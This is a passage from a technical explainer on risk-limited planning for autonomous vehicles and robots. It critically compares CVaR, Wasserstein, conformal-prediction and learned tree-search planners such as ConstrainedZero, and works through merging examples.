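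CVaR computed from samples is still an estimate. With 1,000 samples and a 1% limit, it is an average of ten numbers. Bounding the true value also requires an assumption about how large g can get, since one extremely bad run missing from the sample could change the average by any amount. When Brudermüller and colleagues compared constraints at different sample sizes, only their own constraint, which corrects for sampling error, kept collisions rare and successes frequent with few samples. The CVaR constraint lacked this correction, and its success rate fell as the number of samples grew.

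### Protecting against every nearby distribution

Samples only approximate the true distribution, so another approach is to plan for every distribution close to the sampled one. A *Wasserstein ambiguity set* contains all distributions within a chosen radius r of the recorded samples' distribution. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

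To find the worst distribution in the set, the planner moves the sampled positions nearest the van into it until the movement, averaged over all samples, reaches r. The plan meets a limit of ε for every distribution in the set if the nearest ε share of samples are, on average, at least r/ε from the van. With a limit of 1%, a radius of 1 mm requires an average clearance of 10 cm in the nearest 1% of samples, which raises the 0.80 m CVaR margin to about 0.9 m. With a limit of one in a million, the same radius requires an average clearance of 1 km.

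The radius has to be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with the stated confidence. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, compute such a radius, whereas in earlier planners of this kind it was mostly a setting to tune. One of the two terms in their formula is φ√(ln(1/β) / 2N), where φ is the width of the range that contains all errors. For a 4-metre range and 99.9% confidence, this term is 7.4 cm with 10,000 samples, which would add 7.4 m to the clearance at a 1% limit. The addition to the clearance falls to 7.4 cm with 100 million samples, the number Gracia and colleagues used.

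Their method turns these samples into an *ambiguity tube*, a sequence of ambiguity sets, one for each time step. The planner computes the tube once, and a tree search then checks each new branch against it. The 99.9% confidence covers the whole tube, but the risk limit applies to each time step separately, so it isn't a joint limit. The guarantee also assumes that:

- the motion is linear, or that feedback can make it linear;
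- the disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same distribution;
- the engineer knows a range that contains every possible disturbance.

The known range is the hardest of these to justify for a localisation system that occasionally matches the wrong landmark, because the engineer would have to know the largest error a wrong match could cause.

Gracia and colleagues compared their planner with two older ones that use only the mean and variance. The paper gives the required probability of safety as 0.01, which evidently means a 1% risk limit. In open environments, all the planners usually succeeded, and the older ones were often faster. With Gaussian noise and a passage of width 0.3, both older planners failed in all 100 runs, while the best version of the new planner always found a path, in 24 seconds on average. With non-Gaussian noise, it succeeded in all runs at width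 0.5, where the older planners always failed, but in only a third of runs at width 0.3. The resulting plans succeeded in 99–100% of simulations. The new planner also produced plans for a simulated drone with eight state variables in 4 to 10 seconds, but the paper reports no tests on real vehicles.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a region of known reliability around the output of any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. Suppose a network forecasts where a pedestrian will walk over the next few seconds. The engineer takes recordings of K pedestrians that the network didn't see in training and measures the largest distance between each pedestrian's forecast and actual positions. These K errors are the calibration data.

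If the next pedestrian is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 errors. The method therefore sorts the K recorded errors and uses the one in position (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the radius of a circle around each forecast position. With K = 999 and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. The new pedestrian then stays inside the circles throughout the forecast with probability at least 99%, so a car that keeps out of them has at most a 1% chance of hitting that pedestrian. This guarantee holds for any error distribution and even if the network is poor, although a poor network makes the circles larger.

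The position has to be at most K, which requires K ≥ 1/α − 1. That is 19 recordings for a 5% miss rate, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. The recordings should also be of different pedestrians, since a thousand video frames of one person don't count as a thousand calibration points. Engineers can use the same procedure to set a margin for the error of a learned dynamics model.

In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulate a robot that locates two target regions with noisy sensors. For a target coverage of 95%, the actual coverage over 500 repetitions was 96.3% with 100 calibration points, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

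Each repetition in that test used new calibration data, but a company calibrates its cars once and then uses the result. Some calibration sets give circles that are too small. With 99 recordings and α = 1%, the radius is the largest recorded error, and there is a 37% chance that it will miss more than 1% of future pedestrians. With 299 recordings, a radius equal to the largest error will miss at most 1% with 95% confidence, in line with the 3/n rule. The table compares the number of samples needed, using the closed-form count for the scenario approach.

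| Method | Confidence level | 1% limit | One-in-a-million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test with no failures | 95% | 299 | 3 million |
| Scenario approach, 20 variables | 95% | 4,600 | 46 million |
| Conformal prediction, averaged over calibration sets | None | 99 | 1 million |
| Conformal prediction, largest error | 95% | 299 | 3 million |

None of these methods can establish a one-in-a-million limit from a few thousand recordings.

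### Averages that hide bad cases

The basic conformal guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it averages over all the situations in the data. Suppose 90% of the recorded pedestrians are adults walking steadily and 10% are children who may run. Circles that miss 0.1% of the adults and 9.1% of the children have an overall miss rate of 1%, so they satisfy the guarantee. Outside a school, where most pedestrians are children, the same circles would miss nearly one pedestrian in eleven.

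A *conditional* guarantee holds in each situation separately. Lindemann and colleagues note that such a guarantee cannot cover every possible input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of inputs. An engineer can still calibrate children and adults separately, which takes at least 99 recordings of each for a 1% miss rate. That works only for groups the engineer has thought of and the car can recognise, and each further division by weather, lighting or type of street needs its own data. The engineer can also scale the circle by a second network's estimate of how hard each forecast is. This usually gives larger circles where they are needed, but the guarantee remains marginal.

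The scenario approach and the fresh test both bound only the overall failure probability, so a plan may fail more often in some kinds of scenario. If one scenario in ten contains a child, a plan with a 1% overall failure probability may fail in up to 10% of the encounters with children.

### When the recordings no longer apply

The optimiser can exploit Monte Carlo counts but not conformal circles, because the pedestrian is equally likely to be inside the circles whichever path the car takes. This assumes that the pedestrian doesn't react to the car, but real pedestrians do. A car with larger circles slows down earlier, so more people step out in front of it, and recordings made with a car that slowed down later no longer describe their behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the circles and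 the policy depend on each other.

One remedy is to drive with the current policy, record how people respond, recalibrate the circles, and repeat until they stop changing. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, the method raised the success rate by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. On public roads, the early rounds would involve driving with circles of unknown reliability.

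Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the car. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density, road visibility and social norms as examples, and uses *robust conformal prediction* to allow for such changes. This method assumes a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the recorded one. In a simple version, the limit is the largest amount by which the probability of any event may change. If that amount is 0.5 percentage points, calibrating for a 0.5% miss rate keeps the true rate at or below 1%, and requires at least 199 recordings. If the amount is 1 percentage point or more, the circle must be infinitely large to guarantee a 1% miss rate. The engineer has to choose the limit without data from the new conditions, and the guarantee may fail if the actual change exceeds it.

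### Adjusting the region while driving

*Adaptive conformal inference* needs no assumption about how conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the working miss rate αₜ after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction region missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which enlarges the next region, and a success shrinks the next region slightly. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions, the average miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ), whatever the data. With α and α₁ both 1% and γ = 0.005, the value they used in their experiments, the bound is 199/T. At ten predictions a second, the bound guarantees an average miss rate of at most 2% only after 33 minutes.

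In tests on stock market volatility with a target coverage of 90%, a fixed version of the method failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to the target when averaged over two-year windows. Coverage that holds on average over two years may be enough for investors, but it still allows individual misses, and in driving a single miss at the wrong moment can cause a collision.

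The update rule can even make such a moment more dangerous. If the car drives along a quiet street for ten minutes without a miss, each of the 6,000 successes raises αₜ by 0.00005. By the end, αₜ has climbed from 1% to 31%, and the region is so small that it would miss 31% of the errors in the calibration data. If a child then runs out, the region is at its least reliable. A run of misses causes the opposite problem. Starting from 1%, three misses in a row push αₜ below zero, and the region then covers the whole street for the next 97 predictions, or almost ten seconds. The long-run average is still correct in both cases.

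A smaller γ reduces these swings but makes the method slower to react. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Even an ideal region that misses each time with a probability of exactly 1% would produce about 100 misses in 10,000 predictions, give or take 10. A method that forces the count closer to 100 must sometimes make the region too large or too small to correct for chance. The paper shows that these corrections become necessary when the permitted gap between the average miss rate and its target has to shrink faster than 1/√T. The fixed-step method keeps the gap within a multiple of 1/T, so its reliability fluctuates even when conditions never change. The paper also constructs a method with a looser long-run guarantee. When conditions are stable, this method approaches its target at the same rate as ordinary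 conformal prediction.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods, using a version of the method that adapts to how fast conditions are changing. This result gives a bound on coverage only if the miss probability varies smoothly with αₜ. Even then, the bound is an average over a period and doesn't limit the chance of a miss at a particular moment, such as when a child steps out from behind a van.

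## Learned approximations inside the planner

In a planner, a neural network can replace either the equations of vehicle motion or the slow simulations that estimate the probability of failure. In the first case, engineers can measure the network's errors and add a margin to cover them, much as they do for forecasts of pedestrian movement. The second case is harder because the planner searches for plans with low estimated risk, so it will often find plans whose risk the network has underestimated.

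### A margin for errors in the vehicle model

Engineers may have only an approximate model of how a vehicle responds to its controls, such as one with the wrong value for drag or a network fitted to recorded motion. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses conformal prediction to find a margin that covers the difference between the model and the real vehicle.

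One method calibrates a safety margin for a learned vehicle model on whole planning problems, each with its own start, goal, obstacles and time limit. For each calibration problem, it finds sequences of control commands that succeed according to the model and runs them on the real vehicle. The problem's score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any time step in any of these runs. With 100 problems and a 10% limit on failure, the margin is the 91st smallest score. The planner enlarges every obstacle by this margin, shrinks the goal by the same amount, and plans as if the model were exact. If a new problem comes from the same distribution as the calibration problems, the real vehicle has at least a 90% probability of reaching the goal without a collision.

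The theorem's score covers every sequence the model predicts will succeed, so the guarantee holds whichever one the planner picks. Nobody can run them all, so Natraj and colleagues run ten per problem. This makes the guarantee approximate, and a planner that looks for the shortest path might pick a sequence with a larger error than any of the ten.

The 90% is also an average over planning problems, so if only one problem in ten involves a narrow alley, the vehicle could fail in every alley. The average also includes problems for which the planner finds no plan. If the planner finds plans for only half of the problems, up to 20% of those plans could fail.

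In the first test, a simulated car drives 5% to 20% slower than its model predicts. Its heading is correct, so when it is 20% slower it always covers 80% of the predicted displacement, and it stops 3 units short of a point 15 units away. The goal is a circle with a radius of 5 units. If the planner relies on the model alone, its plan may end just inside the edge of the circle, and the car would then stop outside it. A 3-unit margin prevents this by shrinking the goal's radius to 2 units. But the margin is the same everywhere, including at the start, where the error is zero. If the car starts within 3 units of an obstacle, no plan is acceptable.

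The second test uses a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances and a neural network as the model. With a target success rate of 30%, about 80% of the plans succeeded, and with a target of 90%, all of them did. Plans made without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time. In both tests, the highest target was 90%, which allows 10% of plans to fail. The success rate was above the target at every level, but the planner found plans for fewer problems as the target rose.

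Calibrating a real vehicle this way means running plans that have no margin, almost half of which failed in the quadrotor test. Engineers could run them in an empty field, since the method only needs the distance between the predicted and actual paths.

A single margin also stays the same for every manoeuvre, even though some are more predictable than others. In *Terminal Matters*, Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026) train a network to predict both the next state and how uncertain that prediction is, and their planner uses both to update its belief. When a robot has to push an object to a goal, the planner can choose a longer push from a more stable side because this makes the object's final position less uncertain. The predicted uncertainty has no conformal guarantee, and it may be too small for manoeuvres unlike those in the training data.

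Earlier work took two other approaches. In learned density prediction, a network forecasts how probability spreads over the possible states as the vehicle moves, and the planner adds up the probability that falls inside an obstacle. The second approach bounds the probability of failure using a *stochastic barrier function* B, which is never negative and is at least 1 in every failure state. If engineers can prove that the expected value of B rises by at most c per step, the probability of failure within N steps is at most B(start) + cN. For example, a starting value of 0.2% and a rise of 0.04% per step give a bound of 1% over 20 steps. For a learned model, the proof has to cover the network's output over whole regions of states, which becomes difficult when the state has many variables.

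### Searching a tree of beliefs

When the car passes the van, its best speed depends on what it will see in the next second. The planner therefore needs a policy that adjusts the speed to what the car sees, rather than a fixed path with a margin. To find one, it has to solve a *chance-constrained POMDP*, a POMDP whose policy must also stay within a risk limit.

One way to do this is to build a tree that starts at the current belief and branches for each action, then for each possible observation. Each observation leads to a new belief. With three speeds and two possible observations, looking ten steps ahead produces 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, beliefs.

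Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) present RAO\*, an algorithm that searches only part of this tree. It tracks the *execution risk* of each belief, which is the probability of failing from that point on. For unexplored parts of the tree, it uses an estimate that is never higher than the true risk, so it can safely discard any branch whose estimate exceeds the limit. RAO\* finds the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. Santana and colleagues demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents.

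The optimistic estimate becomes a problem if the search has to stop early, as it often does in a moving vehicle. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, give a small example in which RAO\* stops before exploring one state and counts the risk there as zero. It reports a risk of 1/4 for its policy, but the true risk is 3/4, above the limit of 2/3. Their own algorithm starts with a risk bound of 1, as if every unexplored future ended in failure, and lowers the bound as it finds futures that succeed.

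Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the risk limit is 1%, a slow action has a risk of 0.5%, and a fast one has a risk of 2%. A deterministic planner must always take the slow action, but a planner that randomly takes the fast one a third of the time has an overall risk of exactly 1%, although passengers on the fast trips would still face twice the limit.

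RAO\* works with discrete states, actions and observations. *BetaZero* (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) handles continuous states and observations by combining *Monte Carlo tree search* with a neural network. The search repeatedly follows a promising path down the tree, adds a new belief at the end, estimates the reward that would follow, and uses that estimate to update the average value of each action along the path. Simulating the rest of the run for every estimate would take too long, so the network predicts the future reward instead. It also suggests which actions to try first. Training alternates between running many simulated episodes with the current network and retraining the network on the results.

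The tree represents each belief by a set of sampled states, but the network receives only a summary, typically their mean and standard deviation. This worked well on the benchmark problems, but using the mean alone did not. Beliefs with very different risks can have the same summary. For the localisation system that occasionally matches the wrong landmark, very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. A network that receives only those two numbers has to give the same answer in both cases.

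### Adding a failure predictor

BetaZero discourages failure only through a penalty in the reward. ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, removes the penalty and adds a third output, or *head*, to the network. The value head predicts future reward, the policy head suggests actions, and the new failure head predicts the probability of failure starting from a given belief.

The failure head learns from simulated episodes. Each belief gets the label 1 if the run fails at that step or later, and 0 otherwise, so early beliefs in a failed run get the label 1 even if nothing had yet gone wrong. Training pushes the prediction towards the average label of similar beliefs, so if 3 in 100 runs from them failed, the prediction should be about 3%. This requires failures in the training data. If failures occur once in a million runs, a network that always predicts zero will match almost every label.

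During the search, the planner combines the probability p of failing now with the predicted probability p′ of failing later:

p + δ(1 − p)p′

With δ = 1, p = 0.2% and p′ = 0.9%, the total is 1.1%. The planner averages these totals over its visits to each action to estimate that action's failure probability, F. A δ below 1 gives less weight to later failures, so the planner would underestimate the risk. With δ = 0.95, for example, a failure probability found ten levels down the tree is counted at only 60% of its value.

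Moss and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. This assumption is doubtful, but it can make the result too low by at most p × p′, which is tiny when both are small. It can also make the result almost twice the true value. For example, if p and p′ are both 1%, the formula with δ = 1 gives 1.99%, while the true probability is 2% if the two failures never happen in the same run and 1% if they always do. Errors in p′ matter much more than errors from assuming independence.

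At each belief b, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

Q + cP√N(b) / (1 + N(b, a))

among those whose failure estimate F is at or below a threshold. Q is the action's average reward so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the weight that the policy head gives the action. N(b) and N(b, a) count the visits to the belief and to the action, so the second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets how strong this preference is. The final choice of action uses the same threshold.

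*Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints*, a 2024 paper on planning routes within a limited budget, instead multiplies by 1 − F in its search rule, which penalises routes that are likely to exceed the budget. This factor barely distinguishes between small risks, since it is 0.99 for a risk of 1% and 0.999 for a risk of 0.1%.

### A threshold that moves

Because a fixed threshold can rule out every action, ConstrainedZero gives each belief its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at the target Δ₀. After each update of a failure estimate, the threshold changes as follows:

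Δ(b) ← Δ(b) + η(err − Δ₀)

Here err is 1 if the estimate was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. The planner then clips Δ(b) to the range between the lowest and highest failure estimates among the actions tried so far, which guarantees that at least one action passes. The search uses the larger of Δ₀ and Δ(b) as its threshold, so the threshold can rise above the target but never fall below it.

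ConstrainedZero takes its update from adaptive conformal inference. In pedestrian forecasting, a miss makes the car more cautious, but in ConstrainedZero a high risk estimate makes the planner accept more risk. Moss and colleagues write that the threshold converges to the target, citing Gibbs and Candès, whose theorem is about the average of err. In Gibbs and Candès's method, err records whether a prediction turned out to be wrong. In ConstrainedZero, err is set by comparing two of the planner's own numbers. No observed failure enters the update, so even if the average of err settled at 1%, this wouldn't mean that 1% of runs fail.

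In practice, the clipping probably matters more than the gradual update. With the step size that Moss and colleagues used, 0.00001, a hundred consecutive estimates above the threshold would raise it from 1% to only about 1.1%. If the safest action has an estimated risk of 30%, clipping immediately raises the threshold to 30% so that the planner can take that action. This is sensible in an emergency, but the threshold then no longer limits the risk, and a passenger would not know that it had changed.

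### Results over 100 runs

Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on three simulated tasks. In the localisation task, an agent on a line has to stop within one unit of the origin, and stopping anywhere else is a failure. It can measure its position accurately only near a light ten units away, so it has to move towards the light first and then come back. The aircraft task is a simplified version of ACAS X, in which the aircraft can change its vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. In the carbon storage task, the agent decides where to drill and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground, and any leak is a failure. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed.

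| Version | Localisation (1% limit) | Aircraft avoidance (1% limit) | Carbon storage (5% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| No threshold adaptation | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Search without the network | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| Policy head alone | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Failure head alone | 80% | 0% | 0% |

On the localisation task, ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than BetaZero did with any of the failure penalties tested, which ranged from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero also did not require a search for the right penalty.

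Adaptation makes a striking difference, but the reason may be simple. The program multiplies each action's score by 1 if the action meets the threshold and by 0 if it doesn't. Without adaptation, there may be no action that meets the threshold, in which case every score is 0 and the choice no longer depends on safety. A planner that took the safest action whenever none passed might also have avoided most of these failures. The experiment compares adaptation only with a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from adaptation itself or just from avoiding cases where every score is 0.

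The policy head did almost as well as the full planner, with slightly lower rewards on all three tasks. It applies no threshold when choosing an action, so its safety must come from having learned to imitate the constrained search during training. When the planner used only the failure head and took the action with the lowest predicted risk, it failed in 80% of localisation runs. On carbon storage it never failed, but it earned no reward. The localisation failures could mean that the lowest predictions were often wrong, but looking just one step ahead with five sampled observations per action could also explain some of them.

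A hundred runs are too few to confirm a 1% limit. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 100 runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. One failure, as in the localisation task, raises that upper bound to 4.7%, and five failures raise it to about 10%. The paper reports the aircraft result as 0.00 ± 0.00, but the ± is a standard error, which is always zero when no run fails. The tests also used the same kind of simulation as the training, so they don't measure how the planner would perform if real aircraft behaved differently from the simulated ones.

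Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold while planning with approximations may cause deviations from the intended safety level. They add that a fixed threshold gives no guarantee either, and that adaptation helped the planner reach its target in tests. They also warn that training the network may require more computation than existing planners need. They suggest future work on several simultaneous failure modes and on robot navigation. Moss returned to the subject in a 2025 Stanford thesis, *Safe planning under uncertainty using surrogate models*.

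Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that because the network learns from simulations, nobody knows how large its error will be on real data. They also doubt that a network small enough to run quickly can represent the failure probability exactly. Their own planner estimates risk during the search, removes dangerous actions from the tree and corrects the averages those actions had affected. If the search stops early, every action left in the tree is safe according to the futures sampled so far. They contrast this with planners that adjust a penalty weight during the search, which meet the constraint only once the search has converged. *Planning under uncertainty in safety-critical systems* uses such a method, dual ascent, for problems with continuous actions and observations.

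A plan that is safe in the futures sampled so far may still be unsafe, because planners of this type often represent a belief by a few hundred sampled states. ConstrainedZero used 500 in the localisation task. If there is a 5% probability that a pedestrian is behind the van, about 25 of 500 samples will include one. A hazard with a probability of 0.1% will be missing from all 500 samples about 61% of the time, and the tree will then omit it entirely.

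### Choosing the plans with underestimated risk

An optimiser can pick plans whose risk a network happens to underestimate, even if the network is right on average, just as it can pick plans that passed a sample test by luck. Suppose the car has ten plans for passing the van, each with a true collision probability of 2%. A network estimates each probability with an independent, bell-shaped error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The limit is 1.5%, so the planner should reject all ten.

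Each plan has a 16% chance of an estimate below 1.5%, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 1.2%, although that plan's true risk is 2%. With 100 plans, the lowest estimate averages about 0.75%, and the chance that at least one plan passes even a 1% limit is 90%.

A more thorough search can therefore make the car less safe. Suppose the car also has a slow plan that always passes, has a true risk of 0.5%, and is used only when no fast plan passes. With one fast plan, the car picks it 16% of the time, and the average risk is 0.74%. With ten fast plans and an equally accurate network, the car picks one of them 82% of the time, and the average risk rises to 1.73%, which is above the limit.

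Testing the network on randomly chosen plans wouldn't reveal this problem, because its average error on those plans would be zero. Engineers have to measure the error on the plans that the planner selects. The effect is weaker when similar plans have similar errors. If all ten plans had the same error, the chance that any of them passed would be only 16%.

ConstrainedZero's training corrects some of these mistakes. If the network underestimates the risk of an action, the planner takes that action more often, some of the simulated runs fail, and those failures raise the network's estimate in the next round. This works when failures are common enough to appear in training. If an action's true risk in a particular situation is 2%, a few hundred visits will show the problem. If the true risk is one in 100,000 and the limit is one in a million, even 10,000 visits would probably contain no failure.

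Lowering the planner's limit also helps. If ten plans each have a true risk of 1.5%, the planner would have to reject every plan with an estimated risk above about 0.2% to have at most a 5% chance of accepting any of them. With 100 plans, the limit would have to fall by 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the limit itself, so the network's errors are too large for any threshold to work.

A third option is to test the selected plan again with new simulations. For a 1.5% limit, the plan must complete about 200 simulations without a failure. A plan with a true risk of 2% would pass this test less than 2% of the time. However, a good plan with a true risk of 0.5% would fail it 63% of the time, and a moving car may not have time to run 200 simulations of each plan it considers.

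### Bounds that hold for any choice

The selection problem disappears if the planner has an upper bound on the risk of every plan and all the bounds hold at once, because the bound is then valid for whichever plan it picks. Natraj and colleagues achieve this in theory by measuring the worst error over every acceptable sequence of commands.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) derives bounds for a planner that replaces a detailed POMDP with a simpler one. The paper measures risk by CVaR, here the average total cost of the worst share of runs. It uses the simple model's result and the difference between the two models to calculate a range that contains the detailed model's result. Suppose the simple model gives a CVaR of 40 for braking and 55 for swerving, and each figure may be wrong by up to 5. Braking's CVaR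 is then at most 45 and swerving's at least 50, so the planner can discard swerving without running the detailed model. If the simple model gave 48 for swerving, the ranges would overlap and the planner would need more information.

The planner estimates both the simple model's result and the difference between the models from samples, so the bounds hold only with a stated probability. These estimates can require many samples. According to one standard bound that Pariente and Indelman quote, about 205,000 simulated runs are enough to be 95% confident that the true average cost of the worst 1% of runs exceeds its estimate by no more than a tenth of the range of possible costs. Fewer runs may be enough, and the paper includes newer, tighter bounds.

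Representing a belief by a limited number of sampled states is also an approximation. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente, 2026) bounds the resulting difference from the original POMDP. Its planner applies CVaR to the cost of each step, so that averaging doesn't hide a few dangerous states in the belief. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts three existing tree-search planners to a similar risk measure and proves how one planner's error depends on the number of samples. These guarantees concern costs, so they don't directly bound the probability of a collision.

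Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, directly bound the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget, which counts as failure, for problems in which the planner can observe the state. For each state-action pair, they draw n samples of the outcome and construct a set of transition probabilities consistent with those samples. Working backwards from the last step, they calculate each policy's failure probability under the worst transition probabilities in these sets. If every set contains the true probabilities, the result is an upper bound for every policy, including one the planner chose after looking at the data. If no policy meets the limit on failure probability with a small extra margin, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

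This protection requires a lot of data. Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of state and action, each with at most two possible outcomes, and the sets should all be valid with 95% confidence. If 1,000 samples of one combination contain no failure, the method must still allow a failure probability of 1.9% there. The 3/n rule would give 0.3% for a single combination chosen in advance. Lu and Yi prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can succeed with fewer samples in the worst case. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of combinations and to 1/ρ², where ρ is the extra margin below the risk limit. Halving the margin therefore takes up to four times as many samples. The method also needs a finite list of states, a simulator that can start from any of them, and a solver for the resulting planning problem. None of these is readily available for the car passing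 the van, because its belief about the hidden pedestrian can take infinitely many values.

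## Planning under uncertainty in autonomous driving

Moving vehicles, unlike a parked van, can react to what the autonomous car does. Suppose the autonomous car is trying to merge from a slip road into a busy lane, just ahead of another car. The other driver may brake to make room or hold speed. The autonomous car has a few seconds to find out which, and then has to merge ahead of the other car, merge behind it or stop before the slip road ends.

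### From detections to a trajectory

A neural network turns camera images and laser scans into boxes around nearby objects, and every box is slightly wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace these errors through to the controls of a simulated car. Their detector predicts a Gaussian distribution for each box's position and size. The planner then extends the box on every side by a distance r, chosen so that the lengthways and sideways position errors both stay within r with the required probability. This probability applies to each object separately. If it is 99% and both errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, r is 0.84 m.

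These margins are reliable only if the predicted standard deviations are accurate. On KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings, the average error rose steadily with the predicted uncertainty, but the correlation for individual objects was only about 0.4. The predicted uncertainty therefore separates hard objects from easy ones on average, but this doesn't establish that a 99% box contains the object 99% of the time. Engineers would have to check that on separate recordings.

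A second model then forecasts where each road user will go, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner uses these forecasts to estimate the collision probability of a candidate trajectory, or converts the risk limit into a minimum distance. It optimises the trajectory, follows it for a fraction of a second, and then replans with new data. The planner that Chen and colleagues use looks 5.4 seconds ahead and replans 20 times a second.

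### Why one bell curve is not enough

Suppose the merge will take three seconds, and the other driver is equally likely to hold speed or brake gently, at 2 m/s². Braking would leave the other car 9 m further back by the end of the merge. In either case, its position has a standard deviation of 1 m. A single bell curve with the right overall mean and variance has a standard deviation of 4.6 m and is centred halfway between the two expected positions, where the other car will almost never be. With this curve, a 1% limit on the probability of collision requires the merging car's rear bumper to be 6.2 m ahead of the point that the other car reaches by holding speed. The required distance is only 2.1 m if the planner models the two cases separately.

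The same approximation can also make the plan too risky. If the driver brakes 95% of the time, the bell curve allows the rear bumper to be 3.4 m *behind* that point. The cars then collide whenever the driver holds speed, so the true risk is 5%, five times the limit. Widening the margin by a fixed factor can't correct both errors.

The probabilities also depend on what the merging car does. The other driver might make room half the time if the car stays in its lane, and 80% of the time if it signals and moves up to the line. A planner that treats the 50% as fixed may wait for a gap that would open only if the car moved. In dense traffic it may find no acceptable plan at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A planner that overestimates people's willingness to give way will try to merge when they aren't making room.

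### Planning over another driver's choices

*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and Laine, 2025) models the other driver as choosing between braking and holding speed, with probabilities that depend on both vehicles' positions. Two choices at each of seven time steps give 128 possible sequences. The planner builds a tree of these sequences and chooses its own action at every branch. It may accept a plan that fails in some sequences if those sequences are unlikely enough.

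In the first test, two articulated lorries approach a crossing with no priority rules, each 15 m away and travelling at 20 km/h. The planner tries to cross first and is given the true probabilities of the other driver's choices. The risk limit is 5%. The table gives results from 10,000 simulations, with costs relative to a planner that must be safe in every sequence.

| Planner | Crossed first safely | Runs with a violation | Cost |
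|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every sequence | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Joint limit, older approximation | 47.1% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Joint limit, new formulation | 47.6% | 1.7% | 0.71 |
| Limit at each time step, new formulation | 50.0% | 4.9% | 0.64 |
| Limit after each choice, new formulation | 0% | 0% | 1.01 |

A violation here means coming within 0.6 m of the other lorry, so not every violation is a crash. The older approximation replaces the sudden change from safe to unsafe with a smooth curve, which overstates the risk of near misses. The new formulation is exact at that boundary, but with its joint version, the share of runs with a violation was still only about a third of the 5% allowed. This is because the formulation uses Boole's inequality, which counts every violation in a run, and runs with any violation had about three. The average number of violations per run was therefore 0.0499, almost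 exactly the limit.

The limit at each time step guarantees much less, because the total risk over seven steps at 5% each could reach 35%. The total stayed below 5% only because the violations occurred in the same runs. Limiting the risk after each choice made the planner as cautious as requiring safety in every sequence. A sequence of three choices with a 30% probability each has a probability of only 2.7%, but this version applies the limit to each choice separately, so the planner has to allow for all of them.

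The second test is closer to the merge. A lorry has 15 seconds to change lanes in slow, dense traffic and must get the driver beside it to leave a gap. Here the planner estimated the odds from 100 earlier simulations. The planner that allows for every possible choice completed 69% of its lane changes, the older approximation 71% to 76%, and the new formulation 77% to 81%. No planner collided. With 100 runs each, a difference of nine points could be due to chance. Also, for two of the seven planners, the published shares of successes and timeouts add up to more than 100%.

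Börve and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilistic guarantee no longer holds once the planner uses probabilities learned from data. They collected their data with the most cautious planner driving, so the data may contain little about how people respond to a more assertive lorry.

### When the planner finds no acceptable plan

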